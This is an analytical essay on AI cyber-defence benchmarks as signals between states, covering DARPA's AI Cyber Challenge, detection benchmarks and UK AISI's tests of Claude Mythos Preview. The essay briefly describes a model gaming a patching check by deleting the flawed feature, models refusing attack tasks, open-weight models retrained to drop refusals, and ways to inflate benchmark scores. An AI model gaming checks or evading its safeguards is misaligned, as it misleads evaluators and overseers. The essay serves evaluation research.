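# Cyber-defence benchmarks for frontier AI models as signals between states

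## What the tests measure and when a score becomes a signal

Cyber-defence benchmarks measure how well an AI model finds, exploits or repairs flaws in software. Each benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so testers can compare models. Most of the attention goes to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies publish scores when they launch a model, and government testing bodies publish their own. Other governments then read the scores as evidence of which country's models lead, by how many months, and how soon a country could use them to defend real networks.

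Two government bodies do much of the public testing. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government and is part of its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work for the US government and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Both began as "AI safety institutes" and took their present names in 2025. What they can examine depends on how a developer releases a model. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, but outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service and on the developer's terms.

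### One flaw, from discovery to response

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what it should not. For example, a widely used piece of code for opening photographs might set aside memory according to a size written in the photo file, without checking that the size is right. Such a flaw may go unnoticed for ten years. People discover flaws by reading the code or by feeding the program malformed files until one crashes it. Security specialists call a flaw a zero-day while the people who maintain the code have no fix for it, either because they have only just learned of it or because they do not know about it.

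Next, somebody has to show that the flaw is real, and a photo that reliably crashes the program is enough. An exploit goes further and is working code that uses the vulnerability, for instance to run the attacker's own commands. Turning a crash into an exploit can be difficult because modern software has layers of protection against this kind of mistake, and many crashes never lead to an exploit.

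Patching involves writing the fix and installing it, and people tend to forget the second step. Writing the fix might take an hour, since one added line can check the size. Then every hospital, bank and ministry that uses the code has to install the new version, often without knowing that a product they bought contains it. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the two versions to find the flaw, so releasing a fix makes things worse for a while for anyone slow to install it.

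If an attacker gets into one of those slow organisations, its staff have to detect the intrusion among the ordinary traffic in their logs. They then have to respond by cutting off the affected machines, working out what the intruder reached, removing the intruder and restoring service. An organisation's operational readiness is how quickly it can do all this, from finding flaws to recovering from attacks, with the tools and people it has. Much of that depends on things no AI model supplies, such as an accurate list of the software the organisation runs and a manager with the authority to take a system offline outside working hours.

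### What each kind of test covers

| Kind of test | What the model has to do | Stages it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | Answer questions about security, often multiple-choice | None directly; only background knowledge |
| Capture-the-flag task | Retrieve a hidden string from a target system | Discovery and exploit, on a staged target |
| Reproduction of a known flaw | Produce an input that triggers a flaw which maintainers have already fixed | Proof, and in some tests the exploit |
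| Cyber range | Complete a long chain of steps through a simulated network | Exploit and the intruder's later moves; detection only if someone is defending |
| Patching task | Change the code so that the flaw goes away and the program still works | Writing the patch, but not installing it |
| Incident-response task | Reconstruct an intrusion from logs and other traces, or choose the next step | Detection and response |

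Capture-the-flag tasks always contain a flaw to find, because somebody put one there. A person or model searching real code has no such guarantee, and each false alarm takes up a maintainer's time. A test that counts only successes does not penalise false alarms.

Benchmarks of known flaws are more realistic because they use real bugs in real programs. CyberGym, from Berkeley, tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities in open-source software. ExploitBench takes 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome, and scores how far a model gets towards a working exploit. But when a model is given a description of the flaw, it has much less to discover on its own.

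Patching tasks need two checks. The scorer reruns the input that used to trigger the flaw, and runs the program's own tests to check that its other functions still work. With only the first check, a model could get full marks by deleting the feature that contains the flaw.

In July 2026, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* described a move away from isolated tasks towards realistic environments. Irregular, a testing lab that works with AI companies and governments, had just released a benchmark in which models must take steps such as gaining higher privileges on a machine and reaching a restricted network. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that public cyber benchmarks were already "totally saturated" by the end of 2025. Slater has a commercial reason to dismiss public tests, since he sells AI systems that attack clients' networks to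 find weaknesses. Still, his complaint matters for comparisons between countries, because if the leading model solves 97% of a benchmark and a rival solves 95%, the two may be equally good, or the benchmark may be too easy to separate them.

### Why a "defence" score often measures attack skill

A defender who wants to fix the flaw in the photo viewer must first find it and prove that it exists, and an attacker starts with the same two steps. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), written for an industry body of leading AI developers, describes this skill as inherently dual-use, since a defender could patch a flaw before an attacker exploits it. A headline that calls a vulnerability-finding score a defence score is therefore accurate but incomplete, because the same skill is useful for attack.

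Another reason is that many of these tests exist because developers worried about attacks. Their safety frameworks set thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company promises further checks or safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a model reaches most cyber thresholds when it either significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or carries out an entire attack with no human involved. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a marker. A company that has tested for these abilities can publish the same results as a warning in a risk report or as good news for defenders in a launch announcement.

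The Frontier Model Forum noted that the frameworks generally set no thresholds for what highly skilled, well-funded groups could do with a model, although those groups may be able to do the most harm. This is the case governments care about most. Evidence that a model turns a novice into a competent attacker only indirectly shows what it adds to a state's cyber force, which already employs experts.

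Test results can also be weak evidence for real-world claims. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found that many thresholds rest solely on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios, with weak ties to empirical evidence. In their survey of company frameworks, one of Meta's thresholds was the automated compromise of a fully patched corporate network, and Meta listed solving complex capture-the-flag challenges at a professional's level as the ability that would enable it. That ability may lead to such compromises, but someone would have to show that it does. Another Meta threshold was finding and exploiting critical zero-days "before defenders can find and patch them". Testing the model alone can't establish whether it meets this threshold, because the answer also depends on how fast the defenders are.

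A single percentage score does not reflect the different needs and advantages of attackers and defenders. Even when both need the same skill, they need different amounts of it. If a model finds 60% of the flaws in a program, an attacker may need only one of them, while a defender still has to worry about the 40% it missed. But defenders have the source code, can search it before release, and don't have to avoid detection while they do so.

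### What moves a score besides the model

Two honest testers can run the same model on the same tasks and report very different scores. Much of the difference can come from the harness, the software that gives the model tools, passes it results and collects its answers during a test. If the harness includes a debugger, a tool for watching a program as it runs, the model can see why an attempt failed instead of having to guess. Slater told Axios that Armadin's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, through additional training and human expertise. If so, the result reflects Armadin's whole system, and the underlying model accounts for only part of it.

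Testers also set a token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write during a task. Tokens are the word fragments in which models process text. The limit hardly matters on a short task, but in a cyber range with dozens of steps, a model that runs out of tokens halfway gets the same mark for the unfinished steps as a model that could not do them. Models with the same token budget can also cost different amounts to run, because developers charge different prices per token. Slater wanted the next generation of tests to measure the effort or cost of a success as well as the success itself.

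Repeated attempts can change a score dramatically. If a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.2$, the chance of at least one success is 20% in one attempt, 67% in five and 89% in ten. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the true gain from repeated attempts is usually smaller, and a model with no chance of success gains nothing. The right figure depends on the use. A defender searching the photo viewer's code can try ten times overnight and keep the attempt that works, but an intruder in a closely watched network may not get a second try.

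Safeguards, by contrast, can lower a score. Developers train models to refuse some security requests and add filters. A refusal counts as a failed task, so a capable model that refuses often can score poorly. A government tester may get a version with weaker safeguards, and the published score then describes a model that ordinary customers cannot use. Users can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing, so a score lowered by refusals understates what the model can do for anyone willing to retrain it.

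Memorisation is harder to see from outside. It happens when a model recalls test material, or code that gives the answer away, from its training data. Benchmarks of known flaws are the most exposed, because the fixes and the discussion around them are public. Testers can restrict themselves to flaws that became public after a model's training cutoff, if the developer has disclosed that date truthfully. They can also write new tasks and keep them private, which protects the test from the developer but prevents everyone else from checking it. The US government faced an extreme version of this choice in 2026, when federal agencies had until August 1 to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. Such a process can inform Washington, but a foreign government that hears only the result has to take it on trust.

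### Cheap talk, costly signals and indices

A government needs a reason to believe another government's benchmark score. International relations scholars have studied this sort of problem since long before AI benchmarks existed, mostly in cases of threats and troop movements.

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis separated signals from indices. A signal is a statement or action whose meaning rests on a shared understanding, such as a diplomatic note, and a liar can send one as easily as an honest state can. An index is itself some evidence for what it conveys. Jack Snyder wrote in *Robert Jervis* (2000) that indices are "too costly or too integral to the actor's fundamental make-up to fake". He linked signals and indices to the terms now in common use, cheap talk and costly signals. Cheap talk requires no sacrifice from the speaker,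 whether it is true or false, while a costly signal is a statement or act that is believable because someone bluffing would have to give up a lot to make it.

The condition for it to work is simple. Let $B$ be the benefit of being believed, and let $c_h$ and $c_b$ be the costs of the signal to an honest sender and to a bluffer. The signal separates the two when

$$c_h < B < c_b.$$

A signal is credible when an honest sender would find it worth sending but a bluffer would not. Even a large burden does not distinguish the two if it falls equally on both and both place the same value on being believed.

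James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two ways leaders can create such costs. They can tie their hands by making a public threat or commitment that will lose them support at home if they back down, or they can sink costs by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilising troops. In the model's equilibria, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though that brings a greater risk of war. Fearon also noted that the logic that rules out bluffing does not always hold outside the model, and that it is unclear why.

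Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) added two more kinds of cost. The sender bears instalment costs later whatever happens, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. It bears reducible costs at once but can recover them by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs added no credibility when they were low but a lot when they were high. Only reducible costs raised credibility even when they were low. The experiments did not involve officials reading benchmark tables, so applying the results here is a guess, but it is plausible that a small reputational risk may not make a company more credible.

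CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four mechanisms to AI in its 2023 brief *Decoding Intentions*. It classed public commitments to test models as tying hands, and heavy spending on testing facilities as a sunk cost. CSET also warned that companies lead much of the innovation, that their motives may diverge from those of their home state, and that some signals are unintentional. These warnings apply well to benchmark scores, because a marketing team may publish a score to win customers and a foreign ministry may read it as a statement by the country.

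Fearon and CSET, however, were mainly concerned with intentions, such as whether a state will fight or keep its promise, whereas a benchmark score is a claim about ability. The closer model is an older one from economics, which Quek traces to Michael Spence, in which the difficulty of sending a signal depends on the quality of the thing on offer. A hard exam, for example, is much easier for a good student to pass than for a bad one. A sound benchmark would work like that exam, and its score would be close to an index. But a model can also pass without the ability if it has memorised the answers or runs in a harness that inflates its score. Jervis called this manipulating an index.

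### Concealing and revealing

An honest state has a different problem: proving that it has a capability can destroy that capability. An enemy that learns of a secret way into its missile software can close it, whereas a tank still works after the enemy learns about it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) calls capabilities that are vulnerable in this way clandestine. An adversary will probably disbelieve a bare claim to have one, but a demonstration gives that adversary a chance to develop countermeasures.

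Most earlier scholars concluded that states would keep these capabilities hidden. Green and Long (2020) argued in *Conceal or Reveal?* that revealing them can benefit a state in a long peacetime competition, depending on how unique the capability is and how well the adversary could respond. Austin Long gave the example of a software exploit, which the other side may remove by changing a few lines of code, in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), a podcast from International Security, the journal that published the article. A state should hide a capability that is unique and easy to counter, but it can talk freely about one that has substitutes and that the adversary would need years to counter.

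Their main case is the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the United States could track the submarines and kept this secret until a spy ring revealed it. The Soviets then built longer-range missiles and kept the submarines near home. By the 1980s the United States had regained some of its tracking ability, and this time admirals discussed it in congressional testimony. The admirals were by then confident that Soviet shipyards would struggle to build quiet submarines even once the Soviets knew they needed them.

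States can also show an effect and hide the mechanism, as the United States apparently did with stealth aircraft. James Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommended this course and warned against judging strength by what is on display. American warships looked less impressive than Soviet ones, though they were better, because their designers put missiles inside the hull while Soviet designers crowded the decks with visible missiles, guns and antennae.

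A state loses much less by revealing that its AI model is good at finding software flaws than by revealing a specific unpatched flaw in a rival's software, which the rival could then fix. A rival that learns of the general skill can only hurry to fix its own systems or try to build a similar model. A score on flaws that have already been fixed therefore shows the skill without giving away any secret flaw.

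### What an 80% score would cost to fake

Suppose a company announces that its new closed model reproduces 80% of the flaws in a public benchmark, but the model scores 50% under the conditions its rivals used. The cheapest way to bluff is to make up the 80%. If the company has not published its harness, an outsider who gets 50% cannot prove much, because the company can blame the outsider's harness. A more careful company would actually reach 80% by allowing extra attempts, tuning its harness to the benchmark, and including the public fixes in the training data. This costs computing time and some engineers' wages, far less than building a better model.

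Publishing the weights, harness and token budget makes it harder for a company to invent a score, since anyone can rerun the test and embarrass it. But a rerun does not catch memorisation, because a model that has memorised the tasks will get the same score again. New tasks that the developer has never seen make a high score harder to fake, because the main way left to do well on them is to have the ability.

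A company whose 80% is genuine gives away little by publishing the score alone, beyond the fact that the level is within reach. That fact has some value to rivals. According to *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), the cost of reproducing an AI capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it at the frontier, though mostly because hardware, algorithms and shared knowledge improve. Publishing the harness would give away engineering work, and publishing the weights would give the capability itself to every government that can afford the hardware to run it. The company would give away much less by letting an outside institute run unseen tasks, but a foreign reader would then have to trust the institute.

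The company could instead point to new flaws it has found in widely used software. Such findings are hard to fake, but publishing them before a patch is out is dangerous. The company can partly solve this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its report now, which reveals nothing about the flaw, and the report itself after the fix. Anyone can then confirm that the text existed on the earlier date, but until the report is published, foreign readers have to trust the company.

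## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and other tests of defending

From 2023 to 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge with ARPA-H, a US agency for health research. Teams competed to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Most teams combined language models with fuzzing, which feeds a program malformed inputs to make it crash. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025. DARPA's rules gave more points for repairing a flaw than for finding one.

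### How the competition scored a repair

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reconstructed the challenge's rules and results from the organisers' records. Many of these researchers belonged to the winning team, and others came from two other finalist teams and the organising company. Each finalist team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models, and its system ran unattended for about 143 hours.

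The organisers took 24 real open-source programs, including the network analyser Wireshark, and planted 63 flaws in them. To guard against memorisation, they wrote most of the flaws themselves, modelling them on old ones. An input that triggered a flaw earned one or two points, and a working patch earned three to six. Systems could also earn up to a point for judging whether an automated warning about the code was real, and up to seven for correctly linking the findings that belonged to the same flaw, though wrong links lost points. Slow submissions lost up to half their value, and a system that was right only 40% of the time on a task lost 13% of its points there.

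DARPA (2024) reported that the systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15 in the August 2024 semi-final. They also found one real bug, in the database program SQLite. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) lists 54 flaws found and 43 patched in the final. According to DARPA, discovery rose from 37% to 86% between the two rounds, and patching rose from 25% to 68%.

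DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63, which raised the discovery rate from 77% to 86% even though the systems had found no more flaws. It also described the 68% patching rate as a share of the flaws that teams found, but the 43 patched flaws are 68% of all 63 planted and 80% of the 54 found. The totals combine seven teams' results, so a flaw counts if any team found or patched it. In the semi-final, a system had to prove a flaw itself before it could score for a patch. The final dropped this requirement, which may explain some of the improvement in patching.

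DARPA put the average cost at $152 per task and compared this with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is too generous because DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful proof, patch, judgement of a warning or set of links as a task, so $152 is not the cost of repairing a flaw. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that somebody patched. That overstates the cost of a single repair, because seven teams were working on the same flaws. Neither figure includes the engineers' pay. The systems submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, not counting review and installation.

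### What the scores measured

Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, and the security company Trail of Bits came second with 219.4. Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the gaps between teams to whether the systems kept running. Wireshark alone needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, which probably crashed two of the leading systems. The researchers later ran ordinary fuzzing on the same programs and found 34 of the 63 flaws, and a general coding agent patched 33 when given the crashing inputs. They concluded that a system that reliably applied such standard methods would have finished in the top three. The final was therefore partly a test of dependable engineering, which may be more useful to test if a government wants to defend real networks.

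The winning team's results also depended on test conditions. *PatchIsland*, a paper on Team Atlanta's patching system, reports that the system repaired 84 of 92 flaws in internal tests and 31 of 43 in the live final.

Even a patch that stops the crash and passes the program's own tests can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues checked by hand 53 of the coding agent's patches that had passed every automatic check, and found 20 faulty. In one image library, a patch removed the flaw but made the colours at the edges of pictures come out wrong. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested ten combinations of newer models and coding tools on the same 63 flaws in February 2026. The best combinations correctly patched about 45, compared with 33 for the 2025 agent, but about 20% of their apparently successful patches were still wrong. The most common fault was changing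 the program's normal behaviour. Each combination ran only once, so small differences between them mean little, but the improvement over 2025 is large enough that the August 2025 results are now a historical baseline.

Officials presented the result as help for defenders. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said the technology would "give defenders a much-needed edge" and mentioned adversaries who use AI but did not name a country. Jason Roos, the acting director of ARPA-H, talked about health care and patient safety.

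A foreign government might still take the result as a sign of American strength. The result is better evidence than a score a company publishes when it launches a model, because the organisers hid the flaws from the teams and did the scoring. But it reflects American ability less than DARPA's sponsorship suggests. Team Atlanta included Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, and third-placed Theori had members in both countries. About 94% of the teams' spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Outsiders also had trouble checking the details. DARPA had promised to publish the challenges and logs within weeks of the final, but in 2026 Zhang and colleagues were still waiting for the official release of the competition data.

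### What became of the systems

The systems found real flaws as well as planted ones, and the count of real flaws has changed over time. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025, with 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12. Woeste, of the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which handled the reports to maintainers, wrote in *Hack to the Future* that engineers eventually reproduced 27. Some of the 27 were bugs but not security problems. For example, the maintainers of one program tell users to expect it to throw errors on bad documents.

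DARPA made open-source release a condition of the prizes and later said that all seven finalists had complied. But *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) described all seven systems as largely unusable outside the teams that built them. The winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines in a cloud environment that had been shut down after the final. Some teams had released versions that ran on a single machine, but nobody could easily combine the best parts of different systems.

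Chin and colleagues, several of them from Team Atlanta, built a shared framework to solve this and moved the winning system onto it. The system then found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, took in the framework that April. Other teams kept working too, and Woeste reported that FuzzingBrain, the fourth-placed team's system, had found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, of which maintainers had confirmed 43 and patched 36. These later finds are better evidence of defensive value than the competition score, since maintainers with no stake in the contest accepted the results. DARPA and ARPA-H offered the teams a further $1.4 million to integrate their systems into software that critical infrastructure uses.

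### Looking for intruders

The AI Cyber Challenge did not test whether a system could detect an attack in progress or clean up after one. The best-known test of detection is *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) from Simbian, which sells an automated platform for security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network for attacks. The benchmark gave each model a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and no hint about what to look for. The model had to search the database and submit the exact time of each malicious event. To pass, it had to find at least half of the malicious events in every category of attacker behaviour, such as gaining access or stealing passwords.

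None of the five models tested in the paper passed. Claude Opus 4.6 did best but correctly flagged only 3.8% of malicious events on average. It met the passing threshold in five of 13 categories, and the other four models met it in none.

Simbian published a larger set of results in April 2026, covering 11 models and more than 880 runs. According to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, Opus 4.6 again led, finding 4.49% of events at an average cost of $17.98 per run, while GPT-5 found 2.24% for $1.07. *Simbian cyber defence benchmark finds all 11 AI models fail* (Williams, 2026) reported that the models tested also included open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI.

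Some reports gave the leader's score as 46% instead of 4.49%. The 46% is an average across the categories, while the 4.49% is a share of all malicious events. Both can be true if a few categories produce most of the events and the model misses nearly everything in those but does fairly well in several others. A government that saw only the 46% would think the model much more capable than one that saw only the 4.49%.

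Simbian gains commercially if customers believe that a model needs extra software around it, and its chief executive, Ambuj Kumar, co-wrote the paper. Simbian does not appear to have published scores for models released since April, so the results do not directly measure current models.

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models respond after a break-in. It uses ten compromised cloud machines, with a mix of attacks based on data from 372 real cases. Each model received a read-only copy of the machine's disk and the alerts that a security product had raised. It then had to reconstruct the intrusion, report the machine's weaknesses and write a plan to fix them. Three other AI models graded the reports against 280 checkpoints written by security experts.

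Of 23 models, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest at 72.4%, and no model fully solved any of the ten cases. Every model was better at detecting problems than at planning the repairs, with a gap of 34.7 points for GPT-5.5. Models tended to recommend the obvious first fix and stop. They were also better at identifying malicious programs and accounts (75.4% on average) than at finding what an intruder had hidden to get back in later (58.8%). Since the models only wrote plans, the test does not show whether they could carry out a repair without breaking a working service.

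Most of the researchers worked at the Chinese company Alibaba, which makes the rival Qwen models. Alibaba has little to gain from reporting that an American model leads, so this part of the result is more believable than a win for Qwen would have been.

Simbian's benchmark is unusual in giving the model no lead to start from, while other benchmarks give more help. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) has 7,542 questions about 57 tables of security logs, each with some background on the incident. The best model scored 0.606 out of 1 when the benchmark was released. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) has 51 scenarios, each starting from a known alert.

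### Do models defend worse than they attack?

In MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?*, Kumar said that "the same models that excel at offense fail miserably at defense". But Simbian's benchmark contains no attack tasks, so his comparison relies on attack scores from other tests.

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested the same 16 models on attack and defence in a common harness. The attack tasks were the 39 capture-the-flag tasks in Cybench. The defence tasks came from BOTS v1, an investigation contest from the log-analysis company Splunk, with 31 scored questions about two incidents at a fictional company. Most runs had a spending limit of $2.10 per attempt. The table shows some of the results. Its last column gives the share of defence points that a model earned from the question alone, without access to the logs.

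| Model | Attack (Cybench) | Defence (BOTS v1) | Defence, question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 81.0% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | 73.0% | not tested |
| Kimi K3 | 86.3% | 87.1% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 93.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, first run | 65.8% | 92.1% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, first run | 9.4% | 91.4% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, later run | 87.2% | 78.8% | not tested |
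| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 88.4% | 14.6% |

Twelve of the 16 models scored higher on defence than on attack, or nine if the later GPT-5.6 runs replace the first ones, so these results show no general defence deficit. Subtracting one score from the other would be a mistake, because the two tests share no common scale and 80% may be harder to reach on one than on the other. The change in the models' ranking is more informative. GPT-5.5 led on attack but trailed Claude Opus 4.8 by almost 13 points on defence.

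Refusals explain the strangest results. Claude Fable 5 scored zero on attack because it refused every task, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused about 91% of them in its first run. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, Sol's attack score rose to 87.2% and its defence score fell. Kassianik and colleagues did not attribute either change to verification alone, because other conditions may also have changed between the runs.

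BOTS v1 has been public since 2017, and three of the models could earn about half the defence points without seeing any evidence, probably in part because of memorisation. The results for Terra and Fable are more convincing. Both models earned less than a fifth of the points from the question alone and around 90% with the logs, so they must have learned a lot by investigating. The test was still easier than Simbian's, because models received the answers to earlier questions on 23 of the 31 questions and a hint after each wrong answer.

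Three recent versions of Claude Opus scored 4.49%, 72.4% and 93.9% on three tests of defence within a few months. Improvement between versions is unlikely to explain most of that range. Simbian's own tests show a similar gap between tasks. SecurityInfoWatch's *Simbian launches new security benchmark with AI SOC LLM Leaderboard* reported in June 2025 that models completed 61% to 67% of the tasks when investigating alerts. Newer models found under 5% of malicious events when they had to hunt for them without an alert.

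Strict scoring accounts for part of the poor result. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of clearing Simbian's bar in each of the 13 categories, and the categories were independent. Its chance of passing the whole test would be only

$$0.9^{13} \approx 0.25.$$

A capture-the-flag task, by contrast, requires finding only one route to the flag. Simbian's event count is also demanding, because finding one malicious event adds almost nothing to the score, even though it may be enough for an analyst to raise the alarm. But the leading model cleared only five of the 13 categories, so it would still have failed with a more lenient pass mark.

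Missing tools probably matter as well. Simbian gave the models a simple harness and 50 database queries per hunt. Kumar told Williams that the company reaches 95% accuracy in customers' networks with a more elaborate harness. If so, much of the shortfall comes from the software around the model. But the figure is a vendor's claim about a different task, so it isn't directly comparable with 4.49%. More money alone may not help much. When Kassianik and colleagues doubled DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit on the defence test, its score rose from 73.0% to 73.9%. On the attack test, raising the limit from $0.80 to $2.10 had added about ten points.

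The remaining weakness, in searching without feedback, seems real. A model attacking a system can see whether its exploit worked and use that to decide what to try next. A model searching logs for signs of an attack gets no such feedback, and Black Hat MEA noted that some models in Simbian's test stopped early because they believed they had finished. The same weakness would explain why models in SecRespond did better on problems that an alert had exposed than on those that triggered no alert. It also fits the patching results, where models were good at stopping a crash they could rerun but less reliable at avoiding side effects that no test checked.

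So Kumar's claim is too broad. Current models can defend well when they have a starting point and a way to check their work. The evidence that they are weak at open-ended hunting comes mainly from one vendor's test of older models. None of these benchmarks tests the same model at both attacking and defending the same network with comparable tools and scoring, so they cannot show how much of the gap each cause explains.

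### Why governments seldom quote these scores

The cyber results that governments publish for AI models are mostly attack results. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tested Claude Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag tasks and simulated multi-step attacks. One likely reason is that the state testing bodies, as former safety institutes, look first for dangerous abilities. Another is that a government that wants to look strong gains little from publicising a defence test that no model passed.

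A defensive score also reveals little about a particular country, because any ministry that can buy access gets the same model. Countries differ in their operational readiness. A government could learn much more by testing a model on its own networks. Publishing the results in any detail, however, would show rivals which kinds of intrusion go unnoticed, and they could switch to those methods immediately. Green and Long's reasoning about clandestine capabilities implies that a government should hide this information. DARPA could publish its scores without this risk because the organisers had planted the flaws in copies of public software.

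## Britain's tests of Claude Mythos Preview and later models

On April 7, 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find flaws in "every major operating system and every major web browser". According to *Cyber Security*, a note by the law firm Wiggin on the British government's response, Anthropic held the model back from general release and gave access only to selected users, including UK AISI. Other selected users used it to look for and repair flaws under Project Glasswing.

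Most outsiders had no good way to check the claim, because they couldn't use the model and Anthropic couldn't describe unpatched flaws without helping attackers. The restricted release was some evidence for it, since turning customers away gives up revenue. But the restriction was a costly signal only if Anthropic could have served those customers. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* raised the possibility that Anthropic was short of computing power. If so, holding the model back cost little, and a company with a much weaker model might have done the same.

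### What UK AISI tested

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave Mythos Preview two kinds of test. The first was a set of capture-the-flag tasks, which had grown to 95 by the spring of 2026. UK AISI sorts them into four levels, from "technical non-expert" (such as a data analyst who knows little about security) to "expert". Expert tasks typically require more than ten years' experience, and no model could complete any of them before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, averaged over five runs of up to 50 million tokens, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

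The second kind of test was the cyber range. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, wrote that the institute had started to build its own ranges because capture-the-flag tasks were too simple and unrealistic and represented defensive monitoring poorly. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

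Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and UK AISI expected better results with a larger budget. The model failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems it had to get through before reaching the equipment, so the failure shows little about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

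UK AISI acknowledged that the ranges were easier to attack than many real networks because they had no active defenders, few common defensive tools, and no penalty for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once given access, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

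These tests confirmed that Anthropic had a model with unusually strong attack skills. They did not check the claim about operating systems and browsers, because they used staged targets. A foreign official who read that Britain had "confirmed" Anthropic's announcement could easily have missed this limitation.

### How much ten attempts can show

Three successes in ten attempts is a rate of 30%, but a model with a much higher or lower true rate could easily produce the same result. One standard method, the Wilson interval, keeps every true rate $p$ that would make the observed rate $\hat p$ reasonably unsurprising in $n$ attempts:

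$$|\hat p-p|\le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For 3 successes in 10, true rates from about 11% to 60% meet this condition. An attacker would need an average of about nine attempts to succeed once at the lowest rate, and fewer than two at the highest.

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports UK AISI's later tests of a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate of about 31% to 83%, which overlaps heavily with the range for the earlier version. If the two versions were equally good and nine of their 20 combined attempts succeeded, the newer one would get at least six of those nine by chance about 18% of the time.

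The newer version solved Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. That makes luck alone a less likely explanation, so the newer version was probably better, though the data don't show by how much. Readers of a published score therefore need to know which version the testers used, since two versions with the same name may differ as much as two separate products.

A count of completed runs also treats an attempt that fails at step 31 the same as one that fails at step 3. The average number of steps completed is more informative when few attempts succeed, although the steps are not equally hard and a model can spend most of its budget stuck on one.

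### GPT-5.5 catches up

Within weeks, UK AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Of the previous models, GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%. All four percentages are consistent with 105 attempts per model, for example five attempts at each of 21 tasks. If each model made 105 attempts, GPT-5.5 succeeded on three more than Mythos Preview.

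Mythos Preview had scored 73% in April. Because the same model's score changed by a few points, differences of that size are an unreliable basis for ranking models or countries.

UK AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and later gave the figure as 3 of 10. With so few attempts, neither figure shows a clear difference between GPT-5.5 and either version of Mythos Preview.

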